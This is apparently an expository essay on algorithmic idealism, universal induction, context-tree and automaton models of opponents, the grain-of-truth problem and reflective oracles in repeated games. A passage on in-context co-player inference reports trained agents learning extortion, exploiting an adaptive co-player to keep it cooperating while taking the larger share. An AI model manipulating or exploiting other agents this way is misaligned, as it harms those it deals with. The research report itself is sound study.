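
The values of P are chances rather than beliefs, so an insect walking over the edge of a table has a large chance of falling next even if it is too simple to believe anything. These values depend on the choice of universal machine. Müller, who had searched for natural machines without success, doesn't choose one. He counts a statement as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine, provided the machine is kept fixed.

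An apparent world emerges because the universal prior favours compressible continuations. Müller first proves that if a regularity that a program can check has held for long enough, it will probably continue to hold. He then shows that, for any computable probability law μ, the observer's transition probabilities converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^−K(μ). The observer can then predict well by imagining the process that the shortest program for μ carries out and using a "locator function" to read her own state from it. That process starts in a simple state and unfolds by fixed rules with random inputs. Müller suggests that she would call it her universe and its start the Big Bang.

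Hutter treats the world as real and uses the pointer to locate the observer in it, whereas Müller treats the observer's state as fundamental and the world and pointer as a summary of how that state tends to change.

The theorem guarantees less than this picture suggests. If a law takes 160,000 bits to state, the guaranteed chance of converging to it is only 2^−160,000. The bound is higher for simpler laws, but it doesn't imply that a world as rich as ours is likely. Müller also says he doesn't know whether the chances converge to some computable law with a total probability of one. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) adds that the proofs apply to a model in which observers never forget anything, and calls it premature to claim that the theory has derived the complete physical world we observe.

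### Alice and Bob

Suppose that Alice, a guinea pig in Müller's example, lives in an apparent world of this kind and meets another guinea pig, Bob. A second locator function picks out Bob's state in her world. There are now two sets of probabilities for what Bob will see next:

- P3rd is what Alice's world implies about the creature in front of her.
- P1st is the universal prior applied to Bob's own state, which by Müller's postulate determines what happens to Bob from his own point of view.

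Müller has to prove that the two sets of probabilities agree, a question that doesn't arise in ordinary physics because the world alone determines Bob's chances. He assumes that Bob's state in Alice's world grows one bit at a time and never loses a bit or stops growing permanently. Under this assumption, the difference between the two sets of probabilities tends to zero with P3rd-probability one.

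The proof uses the convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction. Alice's world is computable, so P3rd is too, and the universal prior comes to match any computable law on the data that the law typically produces. By the dominance bound, if P3rd takes 1.2 million bits to describe, P1st can lose at most 1.2 million bits to it on average over Bob's whole history. Spread over ten billion bits of experience, that is about 0.0001 bits per bit. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) gives the condition for agreement, which is that Bob's state is far more complex than P3rd. Müller argues that this holds for the conscious agents we typically meet.

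When P1st and P3rd agree, Alice and Bob share a world in the sense that if Alice will almost certainly see Bob see the sun rise, Bob will almost certainly see it. Müller's later paper, *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), uses this result to answer the charge of solipsism. It argues that asking how many agents exist makes no sense because only states are fundamental. It says the meaningful question is whether P1st and P3rd agree.

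This replaces the problem of other minds with a narrower one. Müller assumes from the start that every finite string is the state of some conceivable observer, so Alice doesn't need evidence that Bob's state has a point of view. He uses compression only afterwards, to show that the point of view usually goes along with the body she sees. A sceptic about other minds would dispute the assumption, and the theorem gives no reason to accept it.

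### Probabilistic zombies

The agreement can fail if Bob's state is too simple. Suppose Bob is a program on Alice's computer that has received only 1s, about a billion of them, and Alice has arranged for the next bit to be a 0, at a moment that no simple rule picks out. P3rd gives the 0 a probability close to 1. But after n 1s, the universal prior usually gives a 0 a probability of about 1/n, so P1st gives it only about one in a billion. Alice will see Bob receive a 0, while from his own point of view he almost certainly receives another 1.

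Müller calls the Bob that Alice then sees on her screen a probabilistic zombie. Philosophers usually use "zombie" for a being that behaves like a person but has no experience. This Bob still has a state, and so a point of view, but he is a very unlikely continuation of the Bob she knew. In Müller's words, the earlier Bob has "fallen out of the universe". Müller's short companion paper, *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017), describes observers as meeting, sharing a world for a while, and then departing.

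In Müller's model an observer always has a next state, but in Alice's world Bob may die. The theorem assumes that Bob survives indefinitely, so it doesn't guarantee agreement if he dies.

### What the probabilities are probabilities of

In *Realism about the external world*, an adversarial collaboration, the philosopher Kelvin McQueen defends the external world against Müller. McQueen asks what moves from one state to the next. Suppose a relative makes one of the improbable transitions that Müller's theory allows while talking to you. If selves are things that travel between states, your relative has gone, and McQueen asks who or what is still talking to you.

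The alternative is that a self is only a series of suitably connected states. McQueen objects that the usual connections are continuities in space and time, which strings of bits don't have. Resemblance between states isn't enough either, because your present state has many possible successors, including one in which you read the next sentence and one in which you read this one again. If we connect each state to its most probable successor, by definition nobody makes an improbable transition.

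Müller replies that the theory doesn't require selves. He imagines Alice being duplicated repeatedly until there are 2^n copies, all of whom remember being her. He regards every copy as equally conscious, so on his view the relative who is still talking to you is conscious too. Alice can use the probabilities to judge what to expect, but no fact in the world determines which copy she became. He compares these probabilities to those of quantum theory, which physicists use successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

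They also dispute the theory's treatment of Boltzmann brains, which are brains with false memories that form by chance out of random matter. In some cosmological models, Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, so anyone who reasons from these numbers should conclude that she is probably one of them and about to disintegrate. Müller holds that she should expect life to go on as usual regardless of the numbers, because an orderly future is a more compressible continuation of her state. McQueen objects that if an insect's state can contain information about the table's edge, a Boltzmann brain's state might contain information about the chaos around it, which would make disintegration predictable.

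Müller answers that almost all such brains have random surroundings, which are uncorrelated with the brain's state, so the state can't help to compress what comes next. Each particular chaotic future is therefore improbable, but there are a great many of them, and their probabilities might add up. According to the paper, the exact argument depends on whether a short program describes a law under which both the memories and the chaotic future would be typical. Müller also accepts that an agent can access only part of her own state, and that earlier publications hadn't dealt with how she should predict with only that part.

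He concedes that the meaning of the probabilities needs more work too. The comparison with quantum theory is imperfect, because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment many times and check the frequencies together, but first-person chances can't in general be checked this way. Alice can't check Bob's, for example, because she sees only the Bob in her world, whose behaviour follows P3rd whether or not P1st matches it. She therefore couldn't learn by observation that the Bob she knew had departed.

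## How computable compression methods handle opponents

A universal inductor could predict what Bob will say from a short program for his whole world, but nobody can run such an inductor. Practical methods replace the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models, and researchers have tested several of these methods in games against another player. In a game the observer also has to act, so a bad prediction lowers its score as well as lengthening its encoding of the other player's moves.

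### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting, which Willems and colleagues published in 1995, is a fast way of averaging over many models of a binary sequence. Each model assumes that the chance of the next bit being a one depends on the few bits just before it. The number of bits a model uses can depend on their values. For example, it might use only the last bit if that was a one, but the last two if it was a zero. We can draw each model as a tree that branches on the last bit, then on the one before it, and so on.

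If models can use at most the last two bits, there are five trees. One uses no past bits and has a prior weight of 1/2. The other four branch on the last bit. One of them stops there, one also branches on the bit before it when the last bit is zero, one does so when the last bit is one, and one does so in both cases. Each of these four takes three bits to describe, so it has a weight of 1/8.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, illustrate the method with the sequence 1001. The first two bits serve only as context, and the calculation for the other two goes as follows:

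1. Each tree counts the zeros and ones that have followed each of its contexts. After a zeros and b ones, it gives a one the probability (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), which is Laplace's rule with a half in place of each added one.
2. The third bit is a 0. No context has any counts yet, so every tree gives it a probability of 1/2.
3. The fourth bit is a 1, and follows 00. Three of the trees don't distinguish this context from the previous one, 10, which a zero followed, so they give the 1 a probability of only 1/4. The two trees that do distinguish them have no counts for 00 and give it 1/2.
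4. Three trees have therefore given the two bits a probability of 1/8, and two trees have given them 1/4. The weighted average is 5/32.

The algorithm gets the same 5/32 without listing the trees. At each context it averages the probability of the data if the tree stops there with the product of the results for the two longer contexts below. Listing the trees soon becomes impractical, because there are 458,330 of them with a memory of five bits, and each further bit of memory roughly squares that number. Each new bit of data changes the counts along only one path through the contexts.

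Suppose the sequence keeps repeating 100 until it is twelve bits long. The mixture uses 7.1 bits to encode the last ten of those, whereas the tree that ignores the past would use 10.8. That tree's weight falls from 50 per cent to 4 per cent, and the mixture assigns a probability of 0.84 to the correct next bit, which is a one.

### Rock-paper-scissors and poker

Veness and colleagues built a computable approximation to AIXI that averages over context trees instead of all programs, with a separate mixture for each bit of an observation or reward. The trees use the agent's own actions as context but don't predict them. To choose an action, the agent samples possible futures from the mixture and compares the rewards that follow each option.

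In one of the nine test problems, the agent played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeated rock whenever it had just won with rock and otherwise moved at random. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. While the opponent is moving at random, every move has the same average result, so a good player chooses scissors, the only move that can lose to rock. After such a loss, the opponent will repeat rock, and the player is certain to win with paper. This policy averages 0.25 points per round, the most possible against this opponent. An agent that moved at random until it had a certain win would average only 0.10.

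After 10,000 rounds of experience, and with 5,000 simulated futures per move, the agent averaged 0.25. With a simpler planner that didn't build a search tree, it averaged 0.20.

In Kuhn poker, two players each hold one card from a three-card deck and can either pass or bet a chip. The agent moved second against an opponent that used a fixed strategy from a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The best possible average against this opponent is 1/18 per round, or about 0.056. The agent needed five million cycles of experience to reach an average of 0.06, rounded to two decimal places.

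The context trees record which bits tend to follow which others, and they don't represent the opponent as a player who holds a card and wants chips. In the terms used earlier, this is a device hypothesis. It suits the rock-paper-scissors opponent, whose habit serves no goal. In poker, an agent hypothesis could make most of the experience unnecessary. Someone who knew the rules and assumed the opponent played an equilibrium strategy would have only one frequency left to learn, the one the equilibrium doesn't determine. The context trees have to estimate every frequency from the deals, and if the stakes changed, they would have to learn the opponent's new strategy the same way.

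These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use them for comparison. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) repeated both games and a small grid problem with eight random seeds each. Its agent, AIQI, uses context tree weighting to predict the total reward that will follow each possible action, and usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. AIQI did better than the older agent given the same computing time. However, Kim and Lee stopped the older agent after 10,000 cycles, a five-hundredth of the experience it had needed for near-optimal poker, and they note that it can play optimally with far more computation. AIQI is even further than the older agent from recognising an opponent, because it doesn't predict the opponent's next move.

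### Opponents as small machines

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the other player's reply determines the next state. In *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, Carmel and Markovitch (1996) assume that opponents are finite automata. Their algorithm infers an automaton from the opponent's past behaviour, and the agent then works out the best strategy against it.

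They tested later versions in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player who always cooperates is an automaton with one state, while tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, needs two states.

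Describing an automaton with n states takes about n(1 + 2 log₂ n) bits, because the description must list each state's move and its two possible successors. A player who always cooperates takes 1 bit, and tit for tat takes 6. An automaton that reproduces all the opponent's moves leaves no errors to encode, so the shortest two-part description uses the smallest automaton consistent with the record. Finding the smallest one is computationally hard in general, and practical algorithms often return one that is small but not necessarily the smallest.

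Automata can describe some opponents that context trees can't. Suppose an opponent retaliates once after every third defection. An automaton needs four states to keep count, which take 20 bits to encode. A context tree with limited memory will fail if the defections are far enough apart, because the earlier ones have dropped out of its context.

In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), Carmel and Markovitch found that their model-based agent did better in the iterated prisoner's dilemma than non-adaptive and reinforcement-learning agents. Its results improved significantly when it also explored, trying moves to learn how its rival would respond.

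Exploration matters because the smallest automaton consistent with past play may be wrong about situations that haven't arisen. If both players have always cooperated, the smallest such automaton always cooperates, and the best strategy against it is to defect forever. But the opponent may be a "grim" player, who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Over the next 100 rounds, constant defection would earn 500 points against an opponent who always cooperates but only 104 against a grim player, while continued cooperation would earn 300 against either.

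Carmel and Markovitch (1998) therefore replaced the single model with a distribution over models, and evaluated each action by what the agent would learn from it as well as by the points it would earn. This worked better than other ways of exploring, but the result still depends on the probabilities assigned to the models. If the only candidates are the two opponents above, defecting is the better choice unless the grim player is at least about as probable as the other. A prior based on description length makes the grim player only 1/32 as probable, because its description takes 6 bits instead of 1, so the agent would defect. The five-bit difference results from how we describe automata and is not evidence about how often people bear grudges.

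### Naming one model in company

In *Compression and intelligence*, Dowe, Hernández Orallo and Das (2011) argue that two-part MML, which always selects a single model, is better suited than a Solomonoff-style mixture to agents with limited resources and to cooperative social environments. They connect compression with communication and with "mindreading", or working out what others have in mind.

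In a card game with partners, one player can tell the other the model stated in the first part of an MML message, such as "she bluffs when she has a jack". A mixture contains no such statement, so to share it a player would have to pass on the weights of all the models or the entire record of play. Partners who have agreed on one model can also predict each other's responses to it.

Naming a single model usually takes more bits than using a mixture. For the twelve-bit sequence above, specifying the best tree and encoding the data with it takes 8.2 bits, compared with 7.1 for the mixture, and an MML message would also have to include the tree's probabilities. By the dominance bound, the mixture never needs more bits than it takes to name one of its trees and then encode the data with that tree. For partners, a model they can discuss may be worth the extra bits, but someone facing an opponent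 who might be grim has more reason to keep the alternatives in mind.

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, object that environments drawn from a universal prior will rarely contain other agents. This is compatible with the earlier argument that a universal inductor would come to give most of its weight to programs with other people in them, because that argument applies after a long and varied record. Before any data arrive, most of the weight is on short programs that do little. The objection therefore applies mainly to measures of intelligence such as Legg and Hutter's, which weight environments by the prior and may hardly test an agent's ability to deal with others.

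### When no model in the class is true

Real opponents are rarely context trees or small automata. If every candidate model is false, choosing the one with the shortest total description can lead to bad decisions even with plenty of data.

The model that compresses an opponent's moves best is not always the best one for guessing the next move. Suppose an opponent chooses between two moves in each round. Model A predicts the right move 90 per cent of the time but always gives its prediction a probability of 99.9 per cent. Model B is right 60 per cent of the time and gives its predictions a probability of 60 per cent. Each of A's rare mistakes takes almost ten bits to encode, so A averages 0.998 bits per round, while B averages 0.971. After 1,000 rounds, B's encoding is 27 bits shorter, which a Bayesian would treat as odds of more than a hundred million to one in B's favour, but A is still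 the better choice for a player who needs to guess the opponent's next move.

Giving A an adjustable error rate solves the problem here, since A then needs only about 0.47 bits per round. This remedy doesn't always work. In *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct a classification problem in which standard Bayesian and MDL methods keep making more errors than the best available classifier, however much data they receive. More data is therefore guaranteed to correct a poor choice of model only if the class contains a true model or some further condition holds.

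Grünwald has since worked on a fix that reduces the influence of each observation. Before updating, the method multiplies every model's log loss by a learning rate below one, chosen according to how well the resulting predictions perform. The weights then change more slowly, so a model that fits by luck is less likely to gain most of the weight.

### Opponents that learn

An accurate model of an opponent may become inaccurate if the opponent learns something. Veness and colleagues' guarantee for their method covers only stationary environments, in which the same recent history always gives the same probabilities for what happens next.

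A predictor might keep one running count of how often an opponent cooperates. If the opponent cooperates for 1,000 rounds and then defects for 1,000, the predictor gives the first defection a probability of about 1 in 2,000. It doesn't give defection the same probability as cooperation until after the 1,000th defection. Encoding the whole record takes 2,006 bits, slightly more than the 2,000 it would take with equal probabilities throughout. Starting a new count at the change would reduce this to about 23 bits, including the 11 bits needed to specify when the change happened.

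A code can allow for such changes with a switching prior, like the one that let the triangle change its goal partway along a path. A context tree would also cope with this opponent, because the opponent's last move predicts its next one well. But both methods rely on changes being rare or following a simple pattern. If an opponent revises its strategy every few rounds, the predictor has little time to benefit from each new code.

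Another remedy is prediction with expert advice, in which a learner chooses which of a set of strategies, called experts, to follow instead of searching for a true model. The learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best expert in the set. This guarantee holds without any assumption about the opponent, who may even adapt to defeat the learner. Poland and Hutter (2005) compare this approach with Bayesian learning in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*.

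Applying this to games requires two changes. First, the learner must follow each chosen expert for a run of rounds, and the runs must gradually get longer, because defecting against tit for tat always looks better over a single round. Second, "as well as the best expert" needs a new meaning. Poland and Hutter imagine an opponent that punishes the learner forever once it has tried two different moves. An expert that had always played the first move would have avoided the punishment, but the learner can't know this without trying both. They therefore compare the learner with what an expert could achieve from the learner's current position, even though it may be too late to do well from there.

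The guarantee also takes effect slowly. In the version that Poland and Hutter analyse, the gap between the learner's average loss and the best achievable shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/10), where t is the number of rounds, so halving the gap takes 1,024 times as many rounds. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, a companion paper, extends the guarantee to all computable experts, but the resulting algorithm is uncomputable unless each expert's computing time is limited.

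### Inferring a co-player from context

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks to infer who they are playing against during the game. The networks are sequence models, which take the whole history of a game as input. Their weights stay fixed during a game, so they can adapt to an opponent only by using this history.

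The agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Half of their games were against another learning agent, and half were against a simple player defined by five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced. The researchers tried two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other trained the network to predict actions, observations and rewards, and then shifted its choices towards actions with higher predicted rewards. The second method draws on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to agents that also predict their own actions.

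With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other across ten random seeds. They ended in mutual defection either when the researchers told them who their opponent was or when they trained only against another learning agent.

Weis and colleagues ran further experiments to explain why more information about an opponent destroys cooperation. They trained an agent only against the simple players, and it learned to work out each opponent's strategy and respond well within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned extortion: it rewarded the first just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. Extortion works because an agent that adapts to its opponent can be steered. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both mostly cooperated.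 An agent that already knows its opponent's identity doesn't need to infer it from play, so the other player has less influence over it.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from small networks playing one game. The experiment without simple players also left out the initial training on games between them, so it changed two things at once. Since every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, a more capable agent might learn to defect near the end, when the other player has little time to retaliate.

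The results also don't show that the networks represent any player as having goals. The simple players are devices in the earlier sense, and predicting one requires only estimates of its five probabilities. A network could also treat another learning agent as a set of probabilities that change during the game, and still learn to influence it.

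## Predicting agents that are predicting you

When two learning agents meet, each has to predict a player who is also trying to predict it. If one of them is a universal inductor, no computable hypothesis can beat its forecasts by more bits than the hypothesis is long. But this dominance bound applies only if some program on the inductor's list describes what the other player does. If the other player is also a universal inductor, no program can compute its moves, so the bound doesn't apply.

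A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the process that generates the data. If the weight is zero, the dominance bound sets no limit on the inductor's extra loss. The inductor may still predict well, but nothing guarantees it.

Enlarging the list solves this problem only for an inductor that predicts without acting. M is uncomputable, but one can approximate it from below, and a list of every distribution with that property includes M itself. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, this larger list still leaves out AIXI, which uses such a mixture to choose actions. AIXI has to know which of two actions is worth more, and lower bounds on their values that keep rising may never settle that.

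### The opponent who does the opposite

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins a point if the sides match, and Ben wins one if they differ. Suppose Ann predicts Ben with a program that takes the record of past rounds and returns the probability that he will show heads. Ben has a copy of her program. In each round he runs it and shows the side with the lower predicted probability, or heads if the two are equally likely.

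Ann's program never gives Ben's actual move a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least one bit per round, or 1,000 bits after 1,000 rounds. If she always shows the side she expects from him, she loses every round in which her forecast favours either side. Yet Ben is easy to describe. If Ann's program is 5,000 bits long, his might be 5,050, and anyone who had it could predict him perfectly. Ann could add his program to her hypotheses, but another opponent could then run her improved program and do the opposite of what it predicts. No computable predictor succeeds against every computable opponent. This is Putnam's argument against computable approximations to the universal prior, with an opponent in place of the sequence.

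Ann can avoid being outguessed by tossing a fair coin, which wins half the rounds on average against anyone. But then she can't exploit a predictable opponent. If her program always gives heads a probability of one half, Ben's program finds a tie in every round and shows heads, and she still loses half the rounds on average even though he always makes the same choice.

A universal inductor would do better than Ann's program, since its total loss against Ben's 5,050-bit program is at most about 5,050 bits. It succeeds only because Ben can't run it. If he could consult the inductor and reverse its forecasts, it would lose at least one bit every round, just as a computable predictor does.

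### Learning to play an equilibrium

Game theorists met the same problem when they asked whether rational players would learn to predict each other. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees every move, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, and always plays a best response to her current beliefs. For two players, Kalai and Lehrer show that if each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategy the other has chosen, both will eventually predict future play accurately, and their play will come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

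A grain of truth limits a player's total extra loss, so her forecasts must become accurate. Once both players respond as well as possible to accurate forecasts, neither can gain much by changing strategy alone, which is what a Nash equilibrium requires. Their beliefs about moves that nobody makes can stay wrong, but Kalai and Lehrer prove that in these games the actual play still looks like that of some equilibrium.

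This condition is hard to meet because each player's prior has to include the strategy that the other will choose, and that strategy is a best response to a prior of the same kind. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example where both priors meet it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the possible strategies are to cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects if that comes first, and then defect permanently. A player can also choose no round and defect only if the other does. If Ann expects Ben to start defecting in round 10, and values later points almost as much as present ones, her best plan is to start in round 9. Whatever she believes about which of these strategies Ben has chosen, one of them is her best response, so both players have a grain of truth.

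Adding tit for tat to the list destroys this property. After a round of mutual defection, Ann may want to try cooperating again in case Ben is copying her last move, and no strategy on the list does that. We could add her new strategy, but Ben's prior would then have to include it, which may change his best response to something that isn't on the list. Adding that strategy changes Ann's best response, and so on. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

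### Why the natural classes fail

Nachbar (1996) pointed out a potential conflict between prediction and optimisation in repeated games. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his results as showing that, in games like matching pennies, no class of strategies can meet four conditions together:

1. Each player learns to predict the others.
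2. The class contains simple variants of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails exchanged.
3. For every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomised strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
4. Each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

The conditions conflict, although each looks reasonable alone. Suppose Ann's strategy is deterministic and a best response to her beliefs. By the second condition, the class also contains the strategy that always shows the opposite side to hers. If Ben uses it, Ann loses every round. She would win nearly every round if she had learned to predict him and responded well, so either she hasn't learned or she isn't responding well to what she has learned. The third condition extends the argument to players who randomise.

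Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, similarly conclude that in very simple games where players don't know each other's exact payoffs, the players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, a rational player has a reason to randomise only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If we change the payoffs slightly, by amounts drawn from a continuous range, exact equality has probability zero. Each player therefore makes a definite choice, and an opponent who could predict it would exploit it.

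### An oracle for questions about itself

The known solution to the grain-of-truth problem uses an oracle, an imaginary device from the theory of computation. Programs can query an oracle as they run, and it answers questions that no ordinary program could answer. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. It can't do the same for programs that query the halting oracle itself. That requires a more powerful oracle, which has the same limitation with respect to its own users, so the hierarchy of oracles never ends.

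In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) avoid the hierarchy by using an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. They wanted a foundation for game theory in which other players are an ordinary part of the environment, no more special than a rock. Each question consists of a program, an input and a threshold p. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability equals p exactly, the oracle may answer at random.

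This last rule removes the paradox that defeated Ann. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be false. Always answering no fails in the same way. If the oracle answered yes 70 per cent of the time, the program would output 1 with a probability of only 0.3, so the oracle should always have answered no. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes half the time. The program's probability of outputting 1 is then exactly one half, which is where the rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

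The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.5 and no for thresholds above 0.7. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle uses a single value between these limits as the probability of a 1. This divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so every program becomes a forecaster whose probabilities add up to 1.

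An agent can find such a probability by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie, and ten questions narrow it down to about one part in a thousand. To choose between heads and tails, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with the probability

(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1) / 2,

where V is the expected value of each choice on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.4, the probability is 0.65, and the agent shows heads. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, so the agent may randomise as well.

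Agents of this kind can include one another in their priors because a program that consults the oracle can do everything they do, including averaging over all such programs, updating the weights and picking an action. If Ben's program, including his goal and prior, is 3,000 bits long, Ann's prior over these programs can give it a weight of 2^−3,000, which is enough for a grain of truth. Ann avoids an endless regress of simulating Ben as he simulates her by asking the oracle for the probabilities of his moves instead of running his program.

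### What the theorem establishes

Leike and colleagues prove that this class solves the problem. It contains every computable environment, and for a wide range of priors over the class, including those based on description length, an agent with such a prior has a best strategy that is computable with the oracle. An environment made up of a computable game and other agents using such strategies therefore also belongs to the class, so each agent has a grain of truth even about opponents as powerful as itself.

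Wyeth and colleagues explain that the class meets all of Nachbar's conditions except the third. It contains randomised strategies that no deterministic strategy in the class can imitate even loosely, because their moves depend on the oracle's answers. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, since the class contains only as many strategies and games as there are programs, and nobody can alter the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. There is also some freedom in how the oracle completes programs that never finish. This is enough to adjust the exact probabilities so that heads and tails are equally valuable, which leads players in matching pennies to randomise.

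Leike and colleagues also show that some reflective oracles are limit computable. An algorithm can guess answers to a growing list of questions, test them by running the programs for a limited number of steps, and backtrack when the answers are inconsistent. It revises each answer only finitely many times, so every answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell when that has happened. A player who had to move after an hour would have only the current guess and wouldn't know how close it was to the final answer. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical.

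It also does not imply that every Bayesian agent will play sensibly. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the game. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails, and Ben always shows heads, so Ann wins two rounds in three. Ben could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, and Ann could win every round by always showing heads. Neither changes, because each has one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors and expects any departure from the routine to end all reward. Both correctly predict what will happen as they continue, and each gives some weight to the truth, but they never approach an equilibrium. A grain of truth ensures good forecasts only for the course of action an agent actually takes.

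Kalai and Lehrer's players avoid this trap because they know their payoffs, so they can't believe that showing tails leads to disaster, whatever their prior. When the game is unknown, Leike and colleagues rely on Thompson sampling. An agent that uses it draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. As long as Ann keeps to her routine, the record fits the harmless game and the threatening one equally well. The harmless game therefore keeps its share of the weight, and she will eventually draw it and try something new, even if the threat is real. If all the agents use Thompson sampling over this class, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing a nearly best response tends to 1. They still may not respond well to situations that don't arise.

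### Known and unknown games

The 2016 paper focused on unknown games and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. Wyeth and colleagues provide the missing proof. They construct a single strategy that dominates every strategy in the class, in the same sense that the universal prior dominates every program, and let each player use it as a model of each opponent. Bayesian players who know the repeated game then converge on play close to an equilibrium. The players don't have to know that the others are Bayesian, contrary to the claim in the earlier paper.

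In matching pennies, the only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to toss a fair coin. Players who care almost entirely about the present round end up playing approximately that way, which is surprising because a Bayesian always has a deterministic best response. Those deterministic responses may lie outside the class of strategies that the oracle makes computable.

For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues extend the oracle so that it completes the programs for environments as well as those for players. The game can then be one infinitely long sequence of moves instead of repeated rounds. At the start, players needn't know how many opponents they have, or even that they have any. Each player considers every environment that is computable with the oracle, and some of these environments contain other players. Thompson sampling over these environments is also computable with the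 oracle, and it leads to nearly best responses as before.

The theorem for unknown games covers many priors that favour short programs, but not the standard universal prior. Thompson sampling draws hypotheses according to their weights, so the weights must add up to 1. The proof also requires that an agent with the oracle can compute them to any precision. The usual universal weights add up to less than 1, and one can only approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues considered using the oracle to complete them, but it's unclear whether the completed weights would add up to 1.

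It also concerns only how well the players act and predict. A player who starts with no idea that anyone else exists can converge to nearly best responses without ever separating an opponent from the rest of the environment. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted this from a foundation for game theory, but it means that successful play doesn't show that a player has identified another agent.

All of these results assume that the players consult the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can complete the same unfinished program in different ways, so players with different oracles could hold inconsistent expectations about each other. Sharing an oracle amounts to agreeing in advance on how to resolve every circular question about what each player expects the other to expect. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this critical assumption is hard to justify for real agents. They speculatively suggest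 that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It is much less plausible for strangers, the agents an observer most needs to identify from their behaviour.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In nearly all of this work, players treat their own actions as free choices made from outside the world they are predicting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops this separation. Its agents consider hypotheses about a whole universe, meaning a program or probability distribution that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. After each move, the agent updates the weights of these hypotheses based on both what it did and what it saw.

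This matters when another player may resemble the agent. Suppose Ann plays a single prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Ann thinks Ben probably runs the same program as she does, so she gives a weight of 0.4 to universes in which both cooperate and 0.4 to universes in which both defect, and she divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the four possible pairs of moves.

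If Ann conditions on cooperating, the probability that Ben cooperates is 0.9, and she expects 1.8 points. If she conditions on defecting, the probability is 0.1, and she expects 1.2 points, so she cooperates. An agent that considers only what its move causes would assume that Ben cooperates with probability one half whatever it does. It would expect 1 point from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect. Ann's move doesn't affect Ben's in any of her universes either. The two moves are connected only because she doesn't know which universe she is in, and her own move is evidence about that.

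Universal induction gives Ann a reason to expect such connections. If her program takes 1,000 bits to describe and Ben's is an unrelated program of the same length, a universe that contains both needs about 2,000 bits for the two of them. If he runs a copy of hers, 20 more bits might be enough to say so. An agent that describes itself and its environment separately has to pay for the same program twice, while the joint description pays for it once. The paper measures the similarity by

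S = log [ w(universe) / ( w(agent) · w(environment) ) ],

where each w is a prior weight. With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits saved by describing the two together. Its authors prove that under a universal prior the average of S is always positive. An agent thus already has a model of one agent, itself, from which it can describe others cheaply.

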